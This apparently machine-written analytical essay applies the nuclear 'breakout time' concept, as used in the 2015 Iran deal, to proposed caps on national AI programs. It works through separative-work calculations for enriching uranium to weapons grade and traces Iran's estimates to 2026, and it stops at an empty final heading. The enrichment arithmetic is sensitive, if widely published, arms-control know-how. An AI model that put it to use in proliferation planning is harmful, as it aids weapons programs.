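# Breakout time as a reassurance metric for national AI programs

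## What breakout time means and how it was calculated for Iran

Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach a defined dangerous capability after deciding to break the limits on a program. The term comes from nuclear arms control and became prominent in the negotiations over the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Under the deal, Iran accepted limits on its production of enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The American negotiators wanted limits tight enough that Iran would need about a year to produce the material for a bomb. In 2026, writers on AI agreements began to apply the same idea to a pause or cap on AI development.

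A government that fears a rival's program usually cannot tell what the rival intends, and intentions can change. Breakout time is useful because the government can better estimate how long it would have to react. With a year, it can wait for evidence, consult allies and try sanctions before considering a military strike, whereas with two weeks it may have to act on a suspicion. Officials in Washington held that a full year would leave time to detect a violation and respond by diplomacy or force, according to the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson similarly write in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) that the measure appeals to policymakers because it gives them a number for how long they have to intervene.

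### What the Iranian figure counted

Negotiators reached a framework for the deal in Lausanne in April 2015. The White House's summary of the framework, *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, defined Iran's breakout timeline as the time it would take to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. Fissile material can sustain a nuclear explosion, and in Iran's case it meant uranium enriched to about 90% in the isotope U-235. The White House put the timeline at two to three months then, and said the framework would extend it to at least a year for at least ten years.

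This definition doesn't include building the bomb. At the end of the breakout period, Iran would have uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the compound that enrichment plants process as a gas. It would still have to turn the UF6 into metal, shape the metal into a core, assemble the core with explosives and fit the result to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates that this work would take several months or longer. Davenport and Masterson report that former US officials estimated about a year. They also cite a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 that Iran would need six months to produce the material but about two years to build a bomb.

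The breakout count stops at fissile material, before a weapon is built, because that is roughly the last stage a rival can measure with any confidence. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* points out that fissile material is the hardest of a weapon's main elements to master and the easiest to see from outside. Enrichment takes large plants full of machines that inspectors can count. The later steps are easier to hide, and their progress is harder to quantify.

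In its narrow sense, breakout also covers only plants that a state has declared to inspectors. The Belfer Center's *Decoding the Iran Nuclear Deal* contrasts it with "sneak-out", in which Iran would build and use a secret enrichment plant. The Belfer Center considered sneak-out much more likely, because inspectors would quickly notice weapons-grade production at a declared site, which could lead to a military attack. US intelligence agencies also considered sneak-out more likely. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), described a hybrid in which Iran might make low-enriched gas at a known plant and finish enriching it at a small hidden one. The familiar one-year figure is therefore for the fastest route, not the most likely one. A state that relied on secret sites alone would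 need much longer, as a former US nuclear security official noted in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, but the other side might learn of it much later.

The choice of a single bomb is also a convention. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* argues that Iran would be mad to risk military strikes for one crude device, since a state with one device invites attack and cannot yet retaliate. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) instead defines breakout as the time needed to produce fuel for a small arsenal, which gives a longer time for the same plant. Published figures are therefore comparable only if they share an endpoint. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* treats breakout time as a product of the negotiations themselves. Breakout time does not reveal a state's plans, since, as Davenport and Masterson observe,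 every country has a breakout timeline, including those with no interest in a bomb.

### From natural uranium to one bomb's worth

The calculation starts with the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kg of U-235, roughly the minimum for a first device after allowing for manufacturing losses. At 90% enrichment, that is 27.8 kg of uranium, or about 41 kg of UF6, which is 67.6% uranium by mass. Sources do not always distinguish the mass of U-235 from the mass of enriched uranium. The Belfer Center's definition of breakout, for example, refers to 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium, which contains only 22.5 kg of U-235 and takes a tenth less enrichment work.

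Natural uranium contains 0.711% U-235. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which is slightly heavier. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) at high speed and splits it into a stream with a little more U-235 (the product) and a stream with a little less (the tails, or waste). Because one centrifuge raises the share of U-235 only slightly, engineers connect centrifuges in cascades, where each stage further enriches the product of the stage before. According to the Belfer Center, reaching 90% U-235 takes more than 65 stages.

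To compare tasks and machines, engineers need a measure of effort that does not depend on the particular mixture in the machine. The physicist Paul Dirac worked one out in 1941. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, explain it as follows. Each kilogram of uranium has a "value" that depends only on its concentration x of U-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. Separative work is the value of everything that comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in. For a mass P of product at concentration p, a mass W of tails at w and a mass F of feed at f, that gives:

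SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units, or SWU. The masses of feed (F), product (P) and waste (W) follow from conservation of uranium, F = P + W, and of U-235, F·f = P·p + W·w, where the lowercase letters are the U-235 fractions of each. Together these equations give F = P(p − w)/(f − w). MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a class handout, explains that separative work is proportional to the total flow of material inside an ideal cascade, and therefore to the energy and equipment required. An analyst can rate a plant in SWU per year without knowing what its owner intends to make.

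For one significant quantity from natural uranium, P is 27.8 kg and p is 0.9. The operator chooses the tails concentration. At 0.3%, a common choice, the process needs about 6,060 kg of feed and leaves about 6,035 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass gives 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or 5,360 SWU, the same total that Barzashka and Oelrich report. This total is a small difference between two large numbers, so rounding the inputs can change it substantially. Heinonen uses a rounder figure of 5,000 SWU.

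### The deal's own case

Under the text of the deal published by the UN Security Council (2016), Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years, all of them first-generation IR-1s at its Natanz plant. For 15 years it could not enrich above 3.67%, a level suited to power-reactor fuel, and could hold no more than 300 kg of UF6 at that level. It had to sell any surplus abroad or dilute it to natural uranium. It also had to store its spare centrifuges, including about 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m, under continuous IAEA monitoring, and stop enriching for 15 years at Fordow, a second plant inside a mountain. By the White House's count, the deal cut Iran's low-enriched stock from about 10,000 kg to no more than 300 kg and its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which 1,044 stayed at Fordow without enriching uranium.

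The permitted stock reduces the enrichment work Iran would need to do in a breakout. The 300 kg limit refers to UF6, which contains 203 kg of uranium. Producing that much 3.67% material from natural uranium takes about 4.66 SWU per kilogram, or some 940 SWU in all. Iran would already have done that work when it broke out, leaving 5,360 − 940, or about 4,420 SWU. Calculating the remaining work directly gives the same answer. Enriching the stock to produce 7.6 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 525 SWU, and producing the other 20.2 kg from natural uranium takes 193 SWU per kilogram.

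The 5,060 centrifuges, at 0.9 SWU a year each, provide about 4,550 SWU a year. Dividing the 4,420 SWU required by 4,550 gives 0.97 of a year, or between eleven and twelve months, which is close to the one-year breakout time.

The least certain input is the 0.9 SWU a year assumed for each IR-1. The United States put the figure between 0.9 and 1.0 and Iran used 0.66, according to Heinonen and Simon Henderson's account of the final negotiations for the Washington Institute. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) disclosed that Iran's long-term plan credited each machine with roughly 1 SWU. Iran Watch derives about 0.8 from IAEA data, and the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gets 0.79 from production records at Natanz. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic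 energy organization, gave a higher figure in 2014, when he said the machines yielded "less than 2 SWUs". Heinonen and Henderson took him to be counting in kilograms of UF6, which would make his figure about 1.3 SWU in the usual uranium units. The table shows what each figure implies for a task of 4,420 SWU.

| Output of one IR-1 (SWU a year) | Source of the figure | Output of 5,060 machines (SWU a year) | Breakout time |
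|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | Iran's figure in the negotiations | 3,340 | 15.9 months |
| 0.79 | Wisconsin Project | 4,000 | 13.3 months |
| 0.9 | Low end of the US estimate | 4,550 | 11.6 months |
| 1.0 | High end of the US estimate | 5,060 | 10.5 months |
| 1.3 | Salehi's remark, converted | 6,580 | 8.1 months |

Heinonen and Henderson drew the same conclusion from Salehi's remark, that the real figure might be seven or eight months. Brookings defended an average of 1 SWU. It argued that Iran had spent years trying to build up a large stock as fast as it could, so it had little reason to hold its machines back, and their record was a fair guide to what they could do. That argument seems persuasive for the machines as they then ran, but less so for what Iranian engineers might get out of them later, so Heinonen and Henderson wanted the deal to cap total capacity at 5,000 SWU a year as well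 as the number of machines. The final text required an agreed procedure for measuring the performance of several centrifuge types.

Other analysts also arrived at a year using different assumptions, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Wisconsin Project assumed a bomb with 16 kg of weapons-grade uranium, the amount in an Iraqi design of the 1980s, and estimated that the enrichment would take about 4,000 SWU. The 5,060 machines in its estimate supply almost exactly that in a year. But the estimate leaves out Iran's 300 kg stock. With the stock included and the output per machine raised to 0.9 SWU a year, the same bomb takes about eight months. The smaller bomb shortens the Wisconsin Project's estimate, while the weaker machines and the missing stock lengthen it, and these differences happen to cancel.

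Real cascades would probably enrich uranium more slowly than the formula predicts, because it describes an ideal cascade and Iran had arranged its machines at Natanz to make reactor fuel. *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the final deal, notes that the official estimate allowed for this, and adds that Iran had never produced highly enriched uranium and could not be sure of avoiding technical problems. The official figure therefore came from a fuller model than the one above, with assumptions that the US government did not publish. The simple version still reproduces it to within a few weeks. For the period before the deal, it gives a little under three months for about 9,000 operating machines with plenty of 3.67% material, which is within the White House's range of two to three months.

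### What shortens the time

A stock of enriched uranium greatly shortens breakout time because most of the work of enrichment comes at the start. Only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is U-235, so a plant has to process some 218 kg of it for every kilogram of weapons-grade product. The plant needs about 27 kg of feed if the uranium is already enriched to 3.67%, and less than 5 kg at 20%. Henderson, writing for the Washington Institute in 2021, gave the corresponding work in separative work units (SWU), using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. With tails of 0.4%, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 SWU from 3.67% material and 18 SWU from 19.75% material. A state with a sufficient stock at 20% has therefore already done about nine tenths of the work.

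If the deal had cut Iran's centrifuges to 5,060 but left its large uranium stock alone, breakout would have taken about five months. If it had capped the stock at 300 kg but left 9,000 centrifuges running, breakout would have taken six and a half months. Both limits were needed to reach a year. The 3.67% enrichment ceiling was just as necessary, because a 300 kg cap with no limit on enrichment would have given very little protection. At 20% enrichment, 190 kg of UF6 contains enough uranium for a bomb, and 5,060 centrifuges could finish enriching it in about six weeks.

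The Defense One article compares these quantities to sliders that a negotiator can move in opposite directions to hold breakout time steady. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated this tradeoff for a breakout time of four weeks, which it took as the point where the outside world could no longer respond in time. To break out that fast, Iran would need about 65,000 IR-1 centrifuges with the 300 kg stock of low-enriched gas, but about 30,000 with 1,800 kg.

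More advanced centrifuges do more enrichment work per year. Iran Watch rates the IR-2m at 4 to 5 SWU a year and the later IR-6 at 6 to 10, though the upper figure for the IR-6 reflects Iranian claims. The physicist Rob Goldston calculated from IAEA data for May 2025 that a cascade of 175 IR-6 machines delivered 912 SWU a year, or about 5.2 per machine. Five such cascades (875 centrifuges) would match the capacity of the entire plant that the deal allowed.

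This is why analysts disagreed about the centrifuges in storage. Putting 1,000 IR-2ms back to work would roughly double Iran's capacity, and the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that breakout would then take seven months instead of twelve. It considered this step likely in a real breakout. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, raised a similar objection about some 14,000 spare centrifuges and wanted Iran to destroy its old IR-1s. Brookings replied that installing and balancing centrifuges is slow. Iran had managed about 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the year after, and inspectors would almost certainly notice an attempt to go faster. It added that destroying the spares might do harm, because Iran would then demand a factory to replace machines that wore out, and a legal factory would make a secret one harder to spot. Brookings has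 the stronger argument about the older machines. The IR-2ms are harder to dismiss, since Iran could install a thousand of them in a few months at its past pace.

An operator can also save time by wasting uranium. Raising the tails from 0.3% to 0.4% leaves more U-235 in the waste and requires about a third more natural uranium, but it shortens breakout time in the deal's own case from 11.6 months to 10.4. The effect is larger with enriched feed. Barzashka and Oelrich consider a plant big enough to fuel one power reactor. It could make enough material for 20 bombs a year from natural uranium, or 52 from reactor fuel enriched to 3.3%. Using the same fuel with tails of 1.2% would raise the total to 85.

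Small mistakes with units can matter as much as these choices. Reading the 300 kg limit as uranium instead of UF6 shortens the calculated breakout time by more than a month. With reasonable inputs, the breakout time under the deal's limits, which Iran began to exceed in 2019, was about eight to sixteen months, and a year was a fair central estimate. An uncertainty of several months is large, but everyone in the debate agreed on the physics and could see which input they disagreed about.

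### Terms for the AI version

Applying breakout time to AI requires a few more terms. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and study AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. To train a model, a program adjusts the model's many internal numbers, step by step, until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% of that rate for 100 days, carry out about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. As with centrifuges, the total is the number of machines multiplied by the output of each and by the time.

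Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a new method halves the FLOP that a given capability requires, the same chips can finish the training in half the time. Uranium enrichment has no close parallel, because although Iran could build better centrifuges, no discovery would reduce the 5,360 SWU needed to produce a bomb's worth of material from the same feed and with the same tails. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, such as proposing new methods, writing the code and running the experiments, could make algorithmic progress much faster.

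A state might consider sabotaging a rival's AI program if it expected the program to give the rival a lasting military or economic advantage, or to produce a system the rival could not control. In either case, the state might have no useful response once the system existed, so it would have a reason to act beforehand, perhaps with a cyberattack on a data centre or a strike on its power supply. That reason grows stronger the less time the state believes it has left, so a government confident of a year's warning would be more able to wait.

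## How the one-year standard fared between 2015 and 2026

Iran is the main case in which governments designed an agreement around a target breakout time. Events after 2015 are therefore the best evidence on whether a long breakout time reassures a rival, though they come from a single program.

### Why negotiators chose a year

When talks on a lasting deal began, Iran's breakout time was two to three months. In Brookings' *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (March 2014), the former State Department official Robert Einhorn called this much shorter than the United States could tolerate in the long run. David Albright, the president of the Institute for Science and International Security, told a Senate committee in *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal* (2014) that so little time would leave military action as the only available response. He wanted other governments to have long enough to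 prepare a response that could stop Iran.

Establishing that Iran had broken the rules would take much of that time. Heinonen and Henderson, writing for the Washington Institute, expected this to take several months for almost any violation. Inspectors would need access to the site, and both they and the agencies in Washington would have to reach a technical judgment. Political leaders would then have to accept the finding and persuade other governments of it. Sanctions and diplomacy would come next, and Einhorn argued in Brookings' *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* that a year was more than enough to exhaust both before turning to force. An attack would take the least time. Gary Gambill, a critic of the deal at the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), thought the United States or Israel could inflict whatever damage they were capable of on the enrichment plants within a few weeks.

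Informed people disagreed about these judgments. Albright's institute considered six months adequate under certain conditions. Heinonen, Ray Takeyh and former CIA director Michael Hayden argued in *The Iran Time Bomb*, republished by Derasat, that even a year might be too short, because officials would take so long to validate the first sign of a violation. The one-year figure also had a political purpose. Gambill quotes Gary Samore, a former arms control coordinator in President Obama's White House, as saying that the negotiators needed it to sell the deal to Congress and US allies.

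The one-year target limited how many centrifuges Iran could keep. The United States reportedly first proposed a limit of 1,500 IR-1 centrifuges. Albright calculated that a one-year breakout time allowed about 2,000 if Iran kept a large stock of low-enriched uranium, and 4,000 to 5,000 if it kept little. The deal permitted 5,060, close to the higher estimate. Albright thought a cap on the stock was weaker than a limit on centrifuges, because Iran could stop shipping its surplus abroad at any time.

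### Objections and replies

Many critics objected that the figure covered only declared plants. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, warned instead of sneak-out, the use of secret sites to build a weapon, and urged Washington to rethink its strategy. US intelligence agencies had judged in 2007, with moderate confidence, that Iran would probably use secret sites to make uranium for a weapon. Albright replied that this judgment was out of date, because the exposure of Fordow had since cost Iran much Russian sympathy and made sanctions easier to pass, so Iran had reason not to try again. A tight limit on declared machines would also slow a secret program, because Iran would have to equip any hidden plant from a smaller base. According to the Belfer Center's 2015 guide *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, the deal added monitoring of centrifuge rotor production for 20 years and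 of uranium ore concentrate for 25. This reply is good but depends on the inspections, and the calculated breakout time would have been a year with or without them.

Critics also pointed to the centrifuges in storage. Albright's institute tried to define ways of disabling the plants and found that Iran could probably reverse all of them in less than six months. North Korea had undone similar measures faster than expected. Brookings replied that Iran installed centrifuges slowly and inspectors would notice, which was reasonable at Iran's pace in 2013. But Albright also described how Iran could reinstall them openly, by accusing the United States of breaking its promises and rebuilding in retaliation, while assuring everyone that it was not breaking out. Gambill expected Iran to use the same tactic with uranium, since nobody was likely to start a war over Iran's failure to ship some of it abroad.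 Iran's conduct from 2019 came close to both predictions.

Leaving out the time needed to build a bomb has the opposite effect, and supporters of the deal complained about that too. Davenport and Masterson of the Arms Control Association argue that the omission makes the danger look more immediate than it is. It also suggests that others must stop a state before it has enough material for one bomb, which can help justify a strike. Albright defended the narrower count because the later work is so easy to hide that nobody could rely on the extra months. Both points seem right. An official planning a response should not count on time that nobody can observe, but a leader who tells the public that Iran is weeks from a bomb should include the time needed to build one.

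The deal's defenders said less about what would happen after year ten. Richard Nephew, later the US deputy special envoy for Iran, defended the deal in Brookings' 2015 *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off*. He put the breakout time at a year or more until 2025. Iran could then gradually install advanced centrifuges, but the cap on its enriched uranium stock would last until 2030, and breakout time would probably shrink only after that. Even then, Iran would be years from a bomb made with plutonium, the other possible fissile material. Nephew mainly argued that the deal improved on the existing breakout time of two to three months.

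The cap on the uranium stockpile turned out to offer little protection against better centrifuges. In July 2016 the Associated Press reported an undisclosed understanding that Iran would install several thousand new centrifuges from year 11. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS 2017) noted that the Institute for Science and International Security then cut its estimate of breakout time to four months starting in year 13. The cap was due to still be in force that year. On uranium, then, Nephew and the critics mostly disagreed about whether ten years at the one-year standard justified the concessions, and Albright had wanted about twenty years.

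Gambill questioned whether extra time was worth much. Gambill argued that diplomacy was unlikely to stop a government that had already begun a dash for a bomb, and that Iran might be more afraid to begin if it knew Washington could respond only with a prompt attack. Colin Kahl of the think tank CNAS wanted both time and deterrence, through early detection, assurance against secret sites, and a lasting readiness to use force. Kahl's position is stronger because a plan that relies on prompt attack leaves no time to find out that an alarm was false.

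### What happened to the estimate

Estimates of Iran's breakout time before the deal are rough. Davenport and Masterson put it at two to three months before the interim agreement of November 2013. The White House gave the same range in April 2015, although the interim agreement had by then removed Iran's usable stock of uranium enriched to 20%, a change that Einhorn expected to add a few months. The estimate rose to about twelve months under the final deal. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, gave a similar assessment in January 2019, when President Trump had withdrawn from the deal but Iran was still observing it.

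Iran began to exceed the limits in May 2019. By June 2020 it held 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5% and was running several hundred advanced centrifuges. Estimates of its breakout time had fallen to three to six months. Iran told the IAEA about each step in advance and offered to return to the limits if it received the promised sanctions relief. By 2022, a revived deal would have restored breakout time to only six to nine months, according to the Quincy Institute's *Last Chance for America and Iran* (2022).

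Negotiators failed to revive the 2015 nuclear deal, and Iran went on to enrich uranium to 60%. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said Iran was probably one or two weeks away from having the material for a bomb. Calculating the separative work gives a similar estimate. Just before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated Iran's stock at 440.9 kg of 60% uranium. Enriching enough of it to produce one significant quantity at 90% takes about 62 separative work units (SWU) with tails of 20%, little more than 1% of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. Two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, at the output Goldston calculated, would finish in about twelve days.

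Other estimates from 2025 are much longer because they include building the bomb. Before Israeli and US strikes in June 2025, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could produce the uranium and build a weapon in three to six months, according to a Reuters report carried in Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and the agencies lengthened their estimate to between nine months and a year. A second war began on 28 February 2026 but had not changed the estimate by May, partly because US forces had concentrated on conventional military targets. The estimate of up to a year resembles the 2015 standard, but it also includes the time needed to build the weapon.

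| Period | Estimate | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal, 2013–2015 | 2–3 months | Material for one bomb |
| Under the deal's limits, to early 2019 | About 12 months | Material for one bomb |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Material for one bomb |
| Revived deal proposed in 2022 | 6–9 months | Material for one bomb |
| July 2024 | 1–2 weeks | Material for one bomb |
| Just before the June 2025 strikes | 3–6 months | Finished weapon |
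| After the strikes, and still in May 2026 | 9–12 months | Finished weapon |
| New deal with the 2015 limits (2026 estimate) | 4–5 months | Material for one bomb |
| New deal with no centrifuges or enriched uranium (2026 estimate) | 6–7 months | Material for one bomb |

The last two rows come from a deliberately simple model in Matthew Sharp's *Coming Up Short* (2026). Sharp assumes that Iran first enriches natural uranium to 3.67% until it has the 1,000 kg needed for a bomb, then enriches it all to 90%. Under the 2015 limits, Iran starts with 300 kg and about 5,000 SWU a year of enrichment capacity, and adds two cascades of 170 old centrifuges each month. It reaches 1,000 kg after seven months and needs nearly two more months to enrich it to 90%. Rearranging the cascades brings the total closer to a year.

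Sharp then changes the assumptions to match what Iran could do in 2025, when it was installing about six cascades a month with machines of roughly 6 SWU each. Each month's installations added about 6,100 SWU per year of capacity, more than the entire plant that the deal allowed. Under these assumptions, the deal's limits give a breakout time of four to five months. Removing every centrifuge and all the enriched uranium would add only about two months, because Iran could rebuild so fast. The 2015 limits had worked by restricting what Iran owned, but much of its later advantage came from its engineers' knowledge. Sharp and Nate Swanson write in Foreign Affairs that bombing cannot remove this knowledge.

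Sharp acknowledges a large uncertainty in the model. It assumes that Iran has enough centrifuges ready to install, but strikes have damaged the factories that make them, and IAEA monitoring of production largely ended in 2021. If Iran had to build new machines slowly, breakout would take longer. Sharp would therefore have any deal require destroying stored centrifuges and resuming inspections of centrifuge manufacturing. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Negotiating On Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) observed in May that the Trump administration had not mentioned centrifuge manufacturing or stockpiling.

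The agreement that followed in June 2026 set no such limits. Its only nuclear provision was a pledge by Iran not to procure or develop nuclear weapons, according to New Lines Magazine's *There Is No Iran Nuclear Deal and There May Never Be*, and the two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate the rest. Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, warned that its imprecise language hid their disagreements. In mid-November Iran was still refusing to admit inspectors to its damaged plants until the war permanently ended, as Stephen N R reported in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's 60% enriched uranium since June 2025. Without knowing where that uranium is, what condition it is in, or how many centrifuges survive, nobody outside Iran can calculate a breakout time as confidently as in 2015.

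### Whether a long estimate reassured anyone

A year's breakout time did not satisfy Israel's government or the deal's opponents in Congress. Much of their objection was that Iran would keep the capability to build a weapon, however long using it would take. In January 2014 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Israel would support only the complete dismantling of that capability. Soon afterwards 83 US senators signed a letter demanding that any agreement dismantle Iran's "nuclear weapons program" and close off its paths to a bomb.

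Critics kept worrying while the deal was working. In *One Year to Implementation of the JCPOA* (2017), the Israeli institute INSS acknowledged that Iran's declared stock had dwindled to almost nothing, but it was more concerned about year 11, when Iran would be free to install advanced centrifuges. Critics also expected Iran to spend the money from sanctions relief on aggression in the region, which breakout estimates do not measure. In 2026, the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Are we witnessing a JCPOA redux?* similarly argued that missiles, drones and allied militias matter to Israel as much as the nuclear program does. When Trump left the deal in 2018, the breakout time was still about a year.

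Neither Israel nor the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants while the limits were in force, which supporters can cite in the standard's favor. But the deal itself would have discouraged an Israeli attack, whatever the breakout time, because the United States had just agreed to accept the program. Israel and the United States also evidently tolerated short breakout times for long periods. Iran was two to three months from a bomb's worth of material before the deal, and a week or two from it in July 2024, nearly a year before the strikes. The record better fits the modest claim that a long breakout time removes one reason to attack than the claim that a short one triggers an attack.

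Israel's decision to strike in June 2025 seems to have involved more than the breakout estimate. Announcing the attack, Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within months or a year. But Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had testified in March that US agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. US agencies and the IAEA say that Iran stopped its warhead work in 2003, while Israel has long contended that Iran secretly continued important parts of it. The breakout estimate and the reports of weapons work could both have contributed to the decision. The reports would have been less urgent if Iran had still needed a year to make the uranium for a bomb, and Israel would have been less alarmed by the large stock of 60% uranium if it had believed the weapons work had stopped.

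The 2026 war is harder to attribute to a short estimate. When it began, US intelligence put Iran nine months to a year from a weapon. A week earlier, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff had said that Iran was "probably a week away" from bomb-making material. The Jerusalem Post pointed out that this was theoretical, since Iran had no access to its enriched uranium and no machines to enrich it further. Trump then suggested that Iran had needed only two to four weeks to make a weapon, which experts rejected in Scientific American's *Iran was nowhere close to a nuclear bomb, experts say* (2026). The US government's threat assessment, published in March, did not indicate that Iran had decided to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* concludes that Trump had probably chosen war before the last round of talks ended, and that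 little short of complete Iranian capitulation would have prevented it.

The administration's case did not depend entirely on those claims. As far as anyone knew, Iran still had its 60% enriched uranium, probably in tunnels too deep for US bombs to reach. Vice President JD Vance said the war was meant to ensure that Iran could never obtain a nuclear weapon, which no finite breakout time could guarantee. A cautious government could also doubt an estimate of nine months or more when inspectors could not find the material. Sherman (2026), checking Witkoff's claim shortly before the war, found little public information about the program's condition. Even so, the much longer estimate from US intelligence agencies did not restrain Trump and Witkoff, who cited far shorter times.

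The strikes may also have changed Iran's intentions, which breakout time does not measure. Before the strikes, the Arms Control Association's *The Art of a New Iranian Nuclear Deal in 2025* (2025) warned that an attack could drive Iran to decide to build a bomb. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader and a former defence minister, said that if he could return to the 1990s he would support developing one, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*. Zamirirad (2026), in *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel*, describes a shift in Iran's doctrine from calculated latency, or keeping the option of a bomb open, to calculated ambiguity. In November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, another former adviser to the supreme leader, said that Iran might enrich to 90% for propulsion systems, though this was not an official decision. There is no verified evidence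 that Iran has moved towards a bomb since the inspectors left. If it has become more willing to build one, the months that the strikes added to the breakout estimate offer less reassurance than they appear to.

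## What would count as breakout for an AI program

Everyone in the Iranian debate understood that a breakout would end when Iran had enough uranium for one bomb. AI has no established equivalent, so anyone who wants a breakout time for an AI program must first choose when the count starts and which capability ends it.

### A pause defined by time

The most direct proposal was rushed to publication in September 2026, before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. It would let developers keep only AI so far below dangerous capability that a skilled team with ample resources would need two to three years to close the gap. The permitted level of capability would follow from that length of time, much as the limit of 5,060 centrifuges followed from the target of a year. Most other designs for a pause set a level directly. They freeze every company where it stands, let the laggards catch up with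 the leader, or cap the chips a company may own or the compute in one training run.

AI systems help build their successors, so the author expects progress from 80% to 100% of the way to danger to take less time than progress from 60% to 80%. A model could therefore be harmless in itself and still leave too little warning. A stock of enriched uranium, by contrast, reduces the work that remains but doesn't make the centrifuges run faster.

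The proposed target is longer than the one-year target for Iran because the author trusts the estimate less. The author wants a true breakout time of at least one year, and would rather plan for three years and get one than plan for one and get four months. Both cases assume an estimate three times too long, whereas reasonable inputs for Iran gave answers that differed by a factor of two. The larger allowance seems sensible, though the proposal includes no calculation to support it. With the same error, a two-year estimate would mean a true breakout time of eight months, so only the upper end of the proposed range meets the author's aim.

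A cap on the capability of permitted models would correspond to the Iran deal's 3.67% enrichment ceiling, and a cap on chips would correspond to its limit on centrifuges. Regulators could loosen one cap if they tightened the other. In the author's example, a pause that allowed OpenAI's GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might give the same breakout time as one that allowed only Anthropic's Fable 5.0 but twice as many chips. Unlike the Iran deal's limits, which were set in advance, the AI caps would tighten when circumstances changed. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the supervising authority might order the destruction of the best permitted model and allow only the one before it.

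Destroying a model means deleting its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and is the counterpart of shipping enriched uranium abroad. The author thought this was already necessary. They guessed that fully automated AI research was one to two years away at the pace of September 2026, so a pause at the existing frontier would probably have missed the target from the first day. The author therefore leaned towards deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But anyone can download the best open-weight models, which the author estimated were six to eight months behind, and no authority can recall them. Adding that lag to the one or two years gives 18 to 32 months for a team that starts from open-weight models and progresses at the same pace. Deleting the leading models would therefore reach the target only on the more hopeful assumptions, and cuts in chips would have to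 make up any shortfall. Deletion is also harder to verify than a uranium shipment, which inspectors can weigh, because they cannot show that a state has kept no copy of the weights.

### When the clock starts

Suppose a government decides in January to break out of a pause. It spends the spring on preparations that the agreement allows, starts a forbidden training run in July, expels the inspectors in October and reaches the dangerous capability the following April. The breakout takes fifteen months if measured from the decision, nine from the first violation and six from the expulsion.

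The standard calculation for Iran could leave out the gap between decision and violation because the enrichment plants were already running. An AI program might first need to collect data, write the training code and try out ideas on small models, perhaps all within the rules. Counting from the decision includes the months this work takes only if the program has not already done it, and a rival cannot easily tell whether it has. A cautious rival would assume that the state has already made every preparation the agreement permits. The first violation would then follow the decision almost at once, so counting from either one gives the same answer, which is nine months in the example.

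The expulsion of inspectors is a poor starting point for measuring breakout time, because a state that relies on secret sites may never expel anyone. Expulsion is more relevant to how much time other governments have left to respond.

From 2019, Iran exceeded the nuclear deal's limits step by step, so outsiders could not name a day on which it decided to break out. Analysts could still estimate its breakout time because the figure is hypothetical. It is how long Iran would need if it decided to break out today. An estimate for an AI program would work the same way, and it could fall without any decision by the government to break out. For instance, if a company trained a forbidden model without its government's approval, the government's breakout time would shorten because the government could take over the company's work.

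### Where the clock stops

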